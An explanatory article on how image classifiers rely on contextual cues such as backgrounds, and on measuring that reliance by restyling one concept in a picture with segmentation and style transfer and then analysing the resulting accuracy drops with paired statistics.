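# How sensitive image classifiers are to concepts within a picture, and how to measure it

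## Image classifiers and the cues they learn

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. Researchers call the labels classes, and a class can be as broad as "school bus" or as narrow as "three-toed sloth". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network on a large collection of labeled pictures, using a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

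The network outputs one score per class. The scores are never negative and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. A picture might score 0.83 for "school bus" and 0.09 for "minibus", with the remaining 0.08 spread over the other classes. The class with the highest score is the network's answer, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures on which that answer matches the label. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper behind the widely used VGG networks, reports top-1 error, which is one minus top-1 accuracy, and top-5 error, which counts a picture as wrong only if the correct class is not among the five highest scores. "Accuracy" with no qualifier usually means top-1 accuracy.

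### ImageNet and Places-365

Accuracy is always measured on a particular set of pictures, which for object recognition is usually ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that the standard version comes from. This version has 1,000 object classes, about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. The organisers withheld the labels of a further 100,000 test pictures, and researchers commonly test on the validation pictures instead. Each class has only 50 validation pictures, so each picture accounts for two percentage points of that class's accuracy.

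The photographs came from Flickr and from search engines, and paid online workers confirmed that each one contained the object named in its label. The instructions encouraged them to accept cluttered scenes and half-hidden objects. The labels are accurate. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five mistakes. But each picture has only one label, and for the classification task the label applies to the whole image. A photograph labeled "croquet ball" may also show a lawn, a mallet and somebody's shoes, and the label doesn't indicate which part of the picture is the ball.

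Places-365 is the counterpart of ImageNet for scenes. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard version with 365 kinds of place, 1,803,460 training pictures and, as in ImageNet, 50 validation pictures per class. The word "elevator" names an object in ImageNet, but in Places it can mean the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the photographer stood. Scene classes also blend into one another, as when a field gradually becomes a forest. Accuracies are lower on Places-365 than on ImageNet. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) reports 73.70% on ImageNet for a VGG network and 54.02% on Places-365 for another VGG network.

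Whether a cue is misleading can depend on whether the classifier is identifying an object or a scene. Grass is only the background to a croquet ball, but it is a large part of what defines a field.

### The main kinds of network

VGG is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the picture and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into larger patterns. ResNet, another family common in this literature, works the same way but has more layers and connections that skip some of them. Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

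A vision transformer drops most of those assumptions. It cuts the picture into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence, so that any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. A picture 224 pixels on a side yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a model with so few assumptions needs more training data. Transformers trained only on ImageNet scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, but training on 14 to 300 million pictures closed or reversed the gap. Their best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a leading result in 2020.

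CLIP is the best-known early vision-language model, a model that handles both pictures and text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text, to turn each input into a list of numbers, so that a picture's list is close to its own caption's and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP runs the class names through the text network and picks the name whose list is closest to the picture's. It matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million training pictures. Later and larger vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, accept a picture along with a question and answer in words.

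### Why training rewards any cue that works

Training looks for weights that make a network's average loss over the training pictures as low as possible. This is true of all of these networks. The loss for each picture measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. It doesn't measure how the network got its answer, so a model can improve by using "any generalizing correlation between images and their labels" (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020, *Noise or Signal*).

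Cows are the standard example of how a classifier can rely on the background. Most photographs of cows show them on pasture, so a network can often recognize cows by detecting grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on a few photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal". This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from a handful of pictures and one company's product.

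In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules are equally accurate on test pictures that resemble the training pictures, so accuracy on such a test can't show which rule a network learned, however large the test is.

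Backgrounds in real photographs carry a lot of information about the main object. Xiao and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, removed the main object from each picture, and trained networks on what remained. The networks named the class of the missing object correctly in roughly 40 to 50% of test pictures, where guessing would give 11%. Since a network might not use the background when the object is visible, the same team also pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from the backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds, even though the object was in full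 view.

People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that humans recognise an object faster in its expected setting, but lose much less accuracy than a network does when that setting is missing.

### Spurious correlation and distribution shift

The usual name for a cue like the grass is a spurious correlation. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, define it as a pattern that predicts the label during training but is irrelevant to the true label. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers whose definition works just as well for pictures, gives a formal condition. Take a label y and an attribute a, such as the presence of grass. The pair counts as a spurious correlation if, in the training data,

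P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if knowing about the attribute changes the odds of the label. Suppose one training picture in a thousand is a croquet ball, but among pictures with grass it is one in fifty. Then "croquet ball" and grass form such a pair.

Taken literally, the condition is far too broad. It covers every association between an attribute and a label, including the one between wheels and "car", which few people would call spurious. Somebody still has to decide which associations should count, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The second step of *UNMASK* is more useful. It separates the attributes that correlate with labels in the data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on. Counting across the training pictures is enough to find the correlated attributes, but finding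 the ones the model relies on takes experiments on the model.

Newer designs still have this problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports on several hundred ImageNet pictures with high scores on a measure of spurious influence. Some scored high only because the box meant to mark the object was in the wrong place. Others showed a second object that regularly appears with the first, as people do in many of the sports classes, and the model often used this context to infer the class.

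Large vision-language models can also be misled by cues in a picture. An umbrella, for instance, can lead a model to answer "rainy" under a visibly sunny sky. Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading cue seemed to be at fault. After human review and a check with generated pictures, 124 cases remained. None of the fifteen models tested scored above 37.9% on the original pictures in these cases, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored 64 to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Because the team chose cases that a strong model had failed, the low scores don't show how often such errors occur in normal use, and newer versions of the models have since been released. But the result does show that enormous and varied training data did not remove this kind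 of error.

A spurious correlation does no visible harm as long as it holds. It can cause errors under distribution shift, when the pictures a classifier is used on differ systematically from those in its training set. A standard test set hides this problem because researchers usually make it by splitting one collection at random, so the cows stand on grass in both the training and test pictures.

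Beery and colleagues measured the effect of a natural shift using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at those same sites on other days and at nine new sites. The error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The region was the same and the mix of species was similar, so unfamiliar backgrounds explain the gap better than unfamiliar animals do, though they may not explain all of it. When the researchers cropped every picture to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new sites was still more than twice that at the familiar ones. The boxes still contained some background, and the sites also differed in camera, angle and lighting. A natural shift changes many things at once, and accuracy alone doesn't separate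 their effects.

### Tools for changing one thing in a picture

Finding out what a single cue contributes requires changing only that cue in the picture. Software now does much of this editing.

A segmentation model outlines the things in an image by assigning pixels to categories such as "road", "tree" or "person". The result is a mask, which shows where each thing is.

Style transfer gives one image the colours and textures of another while keeping the first image's layout recognisable. For example, it can restyle a street scene using a photograph of snow.

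Diffusion models generate images from a text description, typically by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Some can also edit an existing picture according to a written instruction. Yang and colleagues used one diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to make matched sets of pictures with and without the misleading cue. Because such models make mistakes, they had people check that the pictures fitted their descriptions.

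### A vehicle on a snowy road

In a 2021 MIT study, Santurkar and colleagues were the first to combine segmentation and style transfer into a test of this kind. They also collected real photographs of snowy roads. They searched Flickr for seven ImageNet classes that often appear with roads, including "school bus", "fire truck" and "motor scooter", and found about twenty usable pictures for most of them. A VGG network trained on ImageNet made errors on these pictures. The snowy road may not be the only cause, because a winter photograph of a bus also has flatter light than a summer one, may show snow on the roof, and shows a different bus.

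A network may correctly label a photograph of a fire truck on asphalt but give a different answer when the road is repainted as snow and the truck is left unchanged. One can repeat this edit on every picture that contains a road and count the correct answers lost. The count measures how often the edit causes errors, but it doesn't identify the cause. The network may need asphalt to recognise a fire truck, snow may be a strong cue for another class, such as "snowplow", or the repainting may have left marks that would confuse the network on any surface.

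## What a concept-level transformation is and how one is made

A concept-level transformation changes the appearance of one concept wherever it occurs in an image and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Repainting the road under a fire truck is an example. A concept here is a kind of thing or surface that a person can name and outline in a picture, such as a tree, a person, a road or a signboard. The concept's new appearance, such as snow, graffiti or wood, is called the style.

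In a picture with a dozen trees, transforming the concept "tree" changes the appearance, meaning the colour and texture, of all twelve together. The concept keeps its position and outline, so a tree in the graffiti style is still tree-shaped and in the same place.

Let x be the original picture and m its mask for one concept, a grid of the same height and width with a 1 at every pixel of the concept and a 0 everywhere else. The transformed picture x′ can differ from x only where m is 1.

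An edit can fit this definition even if the original class is no longer correct afterward. Researchers call an edit label-preserving if the original class remains correct, and counting a classifier's wrong answers makes little sense without that property.

Santurkar and colleagues transformed pictures in two steps, detection and restyling, using ready-made networks for both. They edited pictures from the standard test sets of ImageNet and Places-365, which were not in their classifiers' training data.

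### Detecting the concept

Two segmentation models outlined the concepts. One was trained on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines for objects and surfaces. It can find 182 concepts, including grass, sea, clouds and concrete walls. The other was trained on LVIS, which labels only objects, and can find 1,230 of them, including wheels, plates, jackets and trousers. The study needed both models because COCO-Stuff has no label for wheels and LVIS has none for roads.

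Each model outputs a probability that a given pixel belongs to a given concept. Santurkar and colleagues accepted a pixel if that probability was at least 0.80 for the COCO-Stuff model or at least 0.15 for the LVIS model. They chose both thresholds by looking at the results, so another team might have chosen others. The thresholds can reasonably differ this much because two models trained on different lists of concepts can assign very different probabilities to equally good outlines. With either model, a higher threshold tends to leave out parts of a concept, and a lower one tends to include things that don't belong.

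A concept counted as present in a picture if it covered at least 100 pixels. That is about 0.2% of an ImageNet picture in the study (224 by 224 pixels) and about 0.15% of a Places-365 picture (256 by 256). A distant signboard easily covers 100 pixels, so some of the edits must be hard to notice.

In a photograph of a school bus on an asphalt road with trees behind it, the COCO-Stuff model might give "road" a probability of 0.97 in the middle of the lane, 0.85 beside the tyres and 0.60 in the shadow under the bus. The mask includes the lane and the strip beside the tyres but not the shadow, so the shadow stays asphalt in every edited version. If 14,000 pixels pass the threshold, the road fills more than a quarter of the picture and counts as present. The trees get a separate mask.

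### Restyling the whole picture

The second step uses style transfer. The earliest neural method adjusted an output picture over many rounds and had to start again for every new pair of images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues judged that restyling all of ImageNet this way would take prohibitively long. Santurkar and colleagues used a faster network, published by Ghiasi and colleagues in 2017, that can apply the style of any image in a single pass.

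Such a network first converts the photograph into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one pattern, say fine bright speckle, appears at each position. Write z for one number in a map, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in it. A second network takes the style image s as its input and outputs two numbers for each map, a scale γ and a shift β. The restyled value is

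z′ = γ(s) · (z − μ) / σ + β(s).

Subtracting μ and dividing by σ removes the map's overall level and spread, which carry much of the photograph's colour and texture. Multiplying by γ and adding β then gives the map a new level and spread that suit the style.

Suppose the speckle map has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a picture of snow yields γ = 0.5 and β = 5, the new values are 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5. Speckle is now strong everywhere and varies less across positions, but the last two positions still have more of it than the first two. These differences preserve the layout of the scene. The network applies the formula at several layers and then converts the maps back into a picture.

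For the school bus, this produces a picture in which everything is snowy, the bus and the trees included.

### Putting the road back under the bus

The mask confines the change to the road. The appendix in which Santurkar and colleagues list their settings gives no formula for this step. The usual one, with S(x, s) for the fully restyled picture, is

x′ = m · S(x, s) + (1 − m) · x,

worked out separately for each pixel. *Class-Based Styling* (2019), which presents a system for restyling one kind of object at 16 frames per second, describes the same operation in words: cut the object out of the styled picture, cut the background out of the original, and add the two.

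At a pixel of asphalt, m is 1, so the formula replaces the original grey with the white of the restyled picture. At a pixel on the side of the bus, m is 0, so the pixel keeps its original yellow. If the mask is right, the bus has exactly the same pixel values in the edited picture as in the photograph. This is the main advantage of the method over collecting real winter photographs.

Santurkar and colleagues chose fourteen styles by hand. Five could pass for ground under a vehicle: snow, gravel, sand, dirt and water. The others were graffiti, fall colours, wood, metal, mosaic, a floral pattern, fur, black and white, and television static. Drivers will not encounter a furry road, so a failure on one is better evidence of how the network works than of how it would perform in use.

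They collected three example images for each of the fourteen styles, 42 in all, to find out how much depends on the exact pattern. The bus photograph can therefore yield 42 versions with a changed road and 42 with changed trees. For some purposes they kept only eight styles: black and white, floral, fall colours, fur, graffiti, gravel, snow and wood. Their published breakdown by style covers all fourteen for the VGG network on ImageNet and these eight for the other classifiers.

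Detection and restyling are separate steps, so one set of masks can be used for every style. In the code that Santurkar and colleagues released, the segmentations and style images are separate downloads, and a restyling script runs once for each style file. Users can also supply their own style file. Testing a classifier on one style took less than eight hours on a single graphics card.

Restyling first and masking afterwards means that μ and σ in the formula come from the whole photograph, so a large yellow bus affects them as well as the road does. The same snow image can then produce slightly different snow under a yellow bus than under a black van. Seyed, Cansever and Hart (2025), in *Improving Masked Style Transfer using Blended Partial Convolution*, call this order standard practice and argue that it often gets the style wrong, with colours that are washed out, too dark or too bright.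 In their alternative, the network computes everything from pixels inside the mask.

They compared the two methods on 500 photographs, each with a random mask and one of eleven styles, and asked a viewer which result was closer to the style image. The viewer judged their own method better in 212 cases, worse in 5 and the same in 283. It tended to win where the colours inside the mask differed most from those of the whole picture. The judgments are subjective, the team was evaluating its own method, and it used a different style network from the one in the 2021 study, so the counts can't be applied to the snowy roads. But the problem comes from normalising over the whole picture, so any network that does this will apply the same style slightly differently from one picture to another.

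Seyed and colleagues also report visible seams where the restyled region meets the untouched one. Their method produces these seams too, so they soften the edge of the mask to hide them.

### Cases that strain the definition

Replacing the grass with snow in a photograph of a croquet ball clearly preserves the correct label, because the mask covers the lawn and leaves the ball unchanged. Santurkar and colleagues show one such picture that the VGG network misclassified as "acorn".

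Now suppose the concept is "dog" and the picture shows a poodle. The COCO-Stuff model has one concept for all dogs, whereas ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds. The mask covers the entire animal, and a floral pattern replaces the curly coat that helps distinguish a poodle from a terrier. The photograph still shows a poodle, but the evidence for the breed is gone, and a person might also fail to identify it. "Label-preserving" therefore has to mean that someone could still work out the label from what is left.

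An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives another reason to expect errors when an edit covers the object itself. They used style transfer to put the texture of one thing on the shape of another, such as elephant skin on a cat, and compared how people and networks classified the results. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 17.2% of a VGG network's and 22.1% of a ResNet's. Santurkar and colleagues tested networks from the same two families. Retexturing a whole object is likely to make such a network misclassify it, whatever the network has learned about backgrounds.

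The same difficulty arises less obviously with the concept "person" in a photograph of a suit. The concept and the class have different names, so a list of pairs would not reveal the problem. But the outline of a person includes the clothes, so turning the person to wood also turns the suit to wood. Whether a concept is fair to edit therefore depends on the class it appears with. In a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, "person" is a good concept to transform, as long as the mask excludes the fish.

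Santurkar and colleagues removed pairs like these by hand, but only for one part of their work. Their paper is mainly about model editing, which means using a few example pictures to change the weights in one layer of a trained network so that it treats, say, a wooden wheel like any other wheel. The examples come from one class, and the edit succeeds if the network also makes fewer errors on other classes that contain wheels.

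To find test cases, they first used a program to select concepts that affected at least three classes, appeared in at least 20% of each class's test pictures, and lowered accuracy on those pictures by at least 15%. "Dog" could easily pass that filter, but an edit that teaches the network to call a floral-patterned dog a terrier can't be expected to help with poodles and may do harm. Including such a case would penalise editing methods for a failure that none of them could avoid. So they went through the concept-class pairs and dropped those in which the concept overlapped heavily with the class object or was essential for recognising it. On ImageNet, they typically excluded broad animal concepts, such as "bird" or "dog", when the class was a specific kind of animal, and "person" when the class was an article of clothing. They set no numerical limit on the overlap, so they decided borderline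 cases by judgment.

Their sensitivity analysis had no such filter. Its charts include "fish" for the class "tench", "sunglasses" for "sunglasses" and "stove" for "stove". If a network loses accuracy on "stove" when graffiti covers the stove, that loss is not evidence of a flaw, so readers have to set these entries aside before drawing conclusions about context. The charts also list "banana" among the concepts in pictures of tench, but the detector seems more likely to have mistaken something else for a banana than to have found a real one.

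Unlike the poodle, snow in a photograph of skis passes the test. Snow is on the COCO-Stuff list of concepts, so the pipeline can turn a ski slope to sand. The skis are untouched, and anyone can still name them. If a network then gives a wrong answer, it was relying on the snow. It is debatable whether that is a fault, since skis appear on snow most of the time and the cue would fail mainly in places like a shop or a garage.

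Scene classes are more complicated because they have no main object for the concept to overlap with. A bed is close to essential for "bedroom", but restyling it doesn't make the label wrong, since a room with a wooden-looking bed is still a bedroom. For many scenes, the concept's presence is what matters, and restyling preserves it. A motel's signboard is harder because restyling can smear the lettering. If the word on the sign was the only thing that distinguished the motel from an apartment block, the edit has destroyed the evidence for the label, as the floral pattern did on the poodle.

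A mask can include part of the object even when the concept is background, as with a sloth in a tree. The sloth clings to the branch and has fur of much the same colour, so a mask for "tree" may include an arm or half the back. The edited picture then shows a sloth that is partly graffiti. Because pixels outside the tree have changed, this is not a concept-level transformation of the tree, although the program that made it will have recorded it as one.

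### Three edits that look similar

Restyling the whole picture amounts to the same procedure without the mask. Geirhos and colleagues used it to make Stylized-ImageNet, giving each ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The method they used, AdaIN, normalises feature maps as described above, but it takes the scale and shift directly from the standard deviation and mean of the painting's feature maps instead of using a second network to predict them. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the style, and they left it at 1, the full effect. They restyled each photograph once.

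Stylising was meant to make texture useless as a cue while keeping the large shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary pictures but only 16.4% of stylised ones. The same design reached 79.0% on stylised pictures after training on them, so most of them still contain enough information to identify the class. The fall to 16.4% shows that the ordinary network depends heavily on the textures it was trained on, or at least copes badly with new ones. It doesn't show where in the picture those textures were. In a stylised photograph of a bus, the road, the trees and the bus have all changed, so we can't tell which change caused an error.

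Simulated snowfall is very different from the snow style, despite the shared name. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, is a set of ImageNet test pictures with artificial damage such as noise, blur and bad weather. Its snow corruption, which comes in five strengths, makes the picture paler and adds random specks over the entire frame, blurred into streaks to look like falling flakes. It needs no mask or style image. The flakes cover the bus as much as the road, and the road is still asphalt beneath them. A classifier may therefore fail on such a picture because the flakes obscure the bus, whereas repainting only the road leaves the whole bus clearly visible.

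Deleting an object also uses a mask, but the hole has to be filled. Xiao and colleagues used black, among other things, when they cut the main object out of ImageNet pictures, and newer tools generate a plausible background. Deletion tests whether a classifier depends on the concept being present, while restyling tests whether it depends on the concept's usual appearance, and the two tests can give different results. A network that recognises trees by their branching outline could misclassify the sloth when the tree is deleted but still classify it correctly when the tree is restyled as wood. The opposite can also happen, because restyling adds something to the picture. A network that doesn't rely on asphalt might classify the bus correctly when the road is deleted but get it wrong when the road is restyled as snow.

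## Measuring sensitivity as a drop in accuracy

Restyling gives every picture that contains a road an edited twin, so one can run a classifier on both versions and compare its answers. The basic measure applies to one combination of model, class, concept and style. Take a model f, a class k such as "school bus", a concept c such as "road" and a style s such as snow. Among the test pictures of class k, keep the n pictures that contain c. The accuracy drop is

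D(f, k, c, s) = accuracy of f on the n originals − accuracy of f on their n transformed versions,

in percentage points. An edit can break a right answer or repair a wrong one, so the drop also equals the number of broken answers minus the number of repaired ones, divided by n. It is negative if the edit repairs more than it breaks.

Santurkar and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy only on pictures that contain the concept. Suppose ten of a class's fifty pictures show a road, and making the road snowy turns five correct answers into wrong ones. The drop is 50 points on those ten pictures. Over all fifty it would be 10 points, which would mostly reflect how rarely the class appears with roads.

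### What each average answers

Most questions require averaging many such drops. To find which concept matters most for recognising a sloth, we average over styles and compare "tree" with "person" or "grass". To find which style lowers accuracy most when applied to trees, we average over classes and compare the styles. To find which of two models is more fragile, we average over concepts, styles and classes, using the same pictures for both models.

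An average drop in accuracy can weight classes equally or by their number of pictures. Suppose an edit makes a classifier get two more pictures wrong in a class of 40 and two more in a class of 4. Accuracy drops by 5 percentage points in the first class and 50 in the second. Weighting the classes equally gives an average drop of 27.5 points, which describes a typical class but depends heavily on the class with only four pictures. Weighting them by number of pictures gives 9.1 points, which describes a typical picture.

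Comparisons between models also depend on each model's initial accuracy. A network with 54% accuracy can lose at most 54 points, 20 fewer than one with 74%. In their model-editing tests, Santurkar and colleagues counted errors only on pictures that the network had classified correctly before the transformation. This makes comparisons fairer, but it ignores pictures that the transformation changes from wrong to right. A transformation that only flips answers on borderline pictures, in either direction, would therefore always look harmful.

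### A worked example with twenty pictures

Suppose a class has 20 test pictures with a tree. The classifier gets 16 right, and 11 after the trees turn to graffiti.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong before | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Score each picture 1 if the edit broke its answer, −1 if the edit repaired it and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (6 − 1)/20 = 0.25, a drop of 25 points. The variance of the scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

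7/20 − 0.25² = 0.2875.

The standard error estimates how much the drop would vary from one set of twenty pictures to another. Here it is √(0.2875/20) ≈ 0.12, or 12 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured drop, which gives 25 ± 23.5 points, or 1.5 to 48.5. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on testing language models, gives the same kind of interval but divides by n − 1 when computing the variance, which would make it ±24.1 points here.

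The interval concerns other pictures of the same class. For these particular twenty, the drop is exactly 25 points.

The calculation is paired, meaning that it compares each picture with its own edited version. Someone who knew only the totals, 16 and 11, would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of pictures and add the two variances:

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.45)/20) ≈ 0.143.

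That gives 25 ± 28.0, an interval that includes zero. Pairing helps because some pictures are easy in both versions and others are hard in both, and comparing each picture with itself cancels these differences. The totals also don't show how many answers changed. The drop would be 25 points with either five answers broken and none repaired or nine broken and four repaired, but the interval would be ±19.0 in the first case and ±33.6 in the second.

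*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever practicable. The same approach can compare how much accuracy two classifiers lose, by subtracting one classifier's score from the other's on each picture and averaging the differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to three or more models tested on the same items.

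An interval that starts at 1.5 points is weak evidence of any drop. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the seven answers that changed. If the edit were as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, a split of six to one or more uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.125.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version of the test too cautious. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.070 here. A third version, based on the normal curve, gives 0.059. All three values are above the customary 0.05, although the interval excludes zero. The normal version disagrees with the interval because it calculates the variance as if there were no drop, which gives a larger variance (0.35) than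 the interval uses. One more broken answer could bring the mid-p value below 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues report a mid-p value of 0.039 for a medical example with 21 pairs and a split of seven to one.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 test items and a single model, the usual 95% interval for accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Paired intervals also missed the true value too often when there were few items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a stated starting assumption about the accuracies. In these small samples, those intervals contained the true value at closer to the intended rate.

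### Resampling pictures, not answers

Applying all 42 style images to twenty pictures would yield 840 transformed versions, but of only twenty different photographs. In the extreme case, if one style turns the classifier's answer for a picture from right to wrong, every style does. The 840 versions then carry no more information than twenty, and the interval should stay at ±23.5. A formula that treats the versions as independent would give ±3.6.

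A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data, can avoid this mistake. It draws twenty pictures at random from the original twenty, putting each one back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn picture keeps its original answer and the answers to all its transformed versions. The bootstrap calculates the average drop for each of 10,000 such samples and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages.

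*Beyond Landmark Extraction* (2026) tests classifiers on damaged pictures of people, with up to five pictures per person. It applies this principle by resampling people instead of pictures.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how much resampling individual results can underestimate variance when both the rows and the columns of a table recur, as in film ratings by customer and film. For a table of twenty pictures by fourteen styles, by Owen's formulas, resampling the 280 individual results captures only about a fifteenth of the variance from differences between pictures and about a twentieth of the variance from differences between styles. Owen instead draws rows and columns separately and keeps the results where they cross, which gives intervals that are usually slightly too wide. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that the same underestimation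 occurs in tables with more dimensions, such as pictures by styles by classifiers.

Resampling the pictures is enough for a claim about these fourteen styles, but a claim about unfamiliar textures in general requires resampling the styles too. Even then, the styles were picked by hand, so they are not a random sample of textures. Santurkar and colleagues report bootstrap intervals but don't specify what they resampled. If they resampled individual answers or only styles, the intervals are too narrow.

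The evidence on bootstrapping small samples is mixed. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares many kinds of interval and finds that the percentile bootstrap, the version described above, is the most robust across settings. Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow for samples of up to 100, and that result is more relevant to a class with ten or twenty usable pictures. The bootstrap also fails if no answer changed, because every resample then shows a drop of zero and the interval has no width.

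### How few pictures there are

ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a concept that appears in 20% of them is in ten pictures. Each of those pictures accounts for 10 percentage points of accuracy, so a 15-point drop amounts to one or two pictures. Santurkar and colleagues used 20% and 15 points as minimums when selecting concepts for their editing tests.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The mid-p test needed about 24 pairs for a difference of 35 points, 43 for 25 points and 104 for 15 points. These are averages over a range of conditions, and the team warns against using them to plan a study. But they suggest that all 50 pictures of a class would usually be too few to establish a drop of 15 points, even if every one contained the concept.

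A result of zero is just as uncertain. If an edit makes a quarter of a classifier's answers wrong on average, about one in 18 tests on ten pictures will still show no effect.

Adding more styles doesn't solve the problem, because they reuse the same photographs. Pooling several classes adds pictures, but the result then describes the group rather than any one class. There are roughly 1,300 training pictures per class, but the network has already learned from them, so its answers on them may be unusually hard to change.

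### Why the largest drops are exaggerated

With 182 concepts, 1,000 classes and 14 styles, there are 2,548,000 possible drops in accuracy for one ImageNet classifier. Many can't be measured because no test picture of the class contains the concept. Santurkar and colleagues found snow in only 246 of the 50,000 test pictures, so at least 754 classes have no picture of snow to transform. But thousands of combinations may remain, and anyone looking for a classifier's weaknesses will start with the largest drops.

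The drops found by a search for large drops are, on average, larger than the true ones, because a drop can be large due to a real effect, bad luck with the pictures, or both. Suppose an edit breaks 10% of answers in every combination and repairs none, so the true drop is 10 points everywhere. If each combination is tested on ten pictures, a search for drops of at least 15 points will keep the 26% of combinations in which two or more answers happened to break. The average drop among them is 23 points, more than twice the true value.

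Stricter significance tests help little when a combination has so few pictures. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 combinations, the exact McNemar test would then require the edit to change at least 16 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. A combination with only ten pictures could never pass, even if all ten answers changed from right to wrong.

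The better remedy is to use one set of pictures to find the large drops and another to measure them. The bad luck that put a combination on the list doesn't carry over to new pictures, so in the example the selected combinations would again show an average drop of 10 points. All versions of a photograph have to go in the same set. If a snowy version were in one set and a gravel version in the other, much of the same luck would be repeated.

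Splitting ten pictures in half leaves five for the measurement, so each one counts for 20 percentage points of accuracy. It may be more practical to search all the validation pictures first, then collect new photographs for the few combinations that stand out.

Santurkar and colleagues used 30% of their transformed pictures to choose the settings of their editing method and 70% to test it. This keeps the choice of settings from inflating their editing results, but it doesn't correct the drops in their sensitivity charts. The charts for a single concept need less correction because they show the classes in which the concept appears most often, regardless of the size of the drop. The charts for a single class highlight the concepts whose transformation lowers accuracy most, so those drops are probably too large.

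### Measures other than accuracy

Accuracy changes only when an edit moves the correct class into or out of first place. If snow lowers the probability of "school bus" from 0.83 to 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.30, the classifier is still right and accuracy doesn't drop. The change in the correct class's probability does measure this loss of confidence. It can also detect an effect with fewer pictures, since each picture shows how much the probability changed as well as whether the answer was right.

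Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so changes near those limits can look negligible. Some researchers therefore use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in which a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is as large as a fall from 0.5 to 0.09.

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) remove a cue from the picture and record how much the logit of the originally predicted class falls. The logit is the raw score that a network computes for a class before converting its scores to probabilities. They note that the predicted label need not change. One weakness of this measure is that the logit can fall without changing any of the probabilities, if every class's logit falls by the same amount. The average effect of a concept's presence on a model's output is called the causal concept effect.

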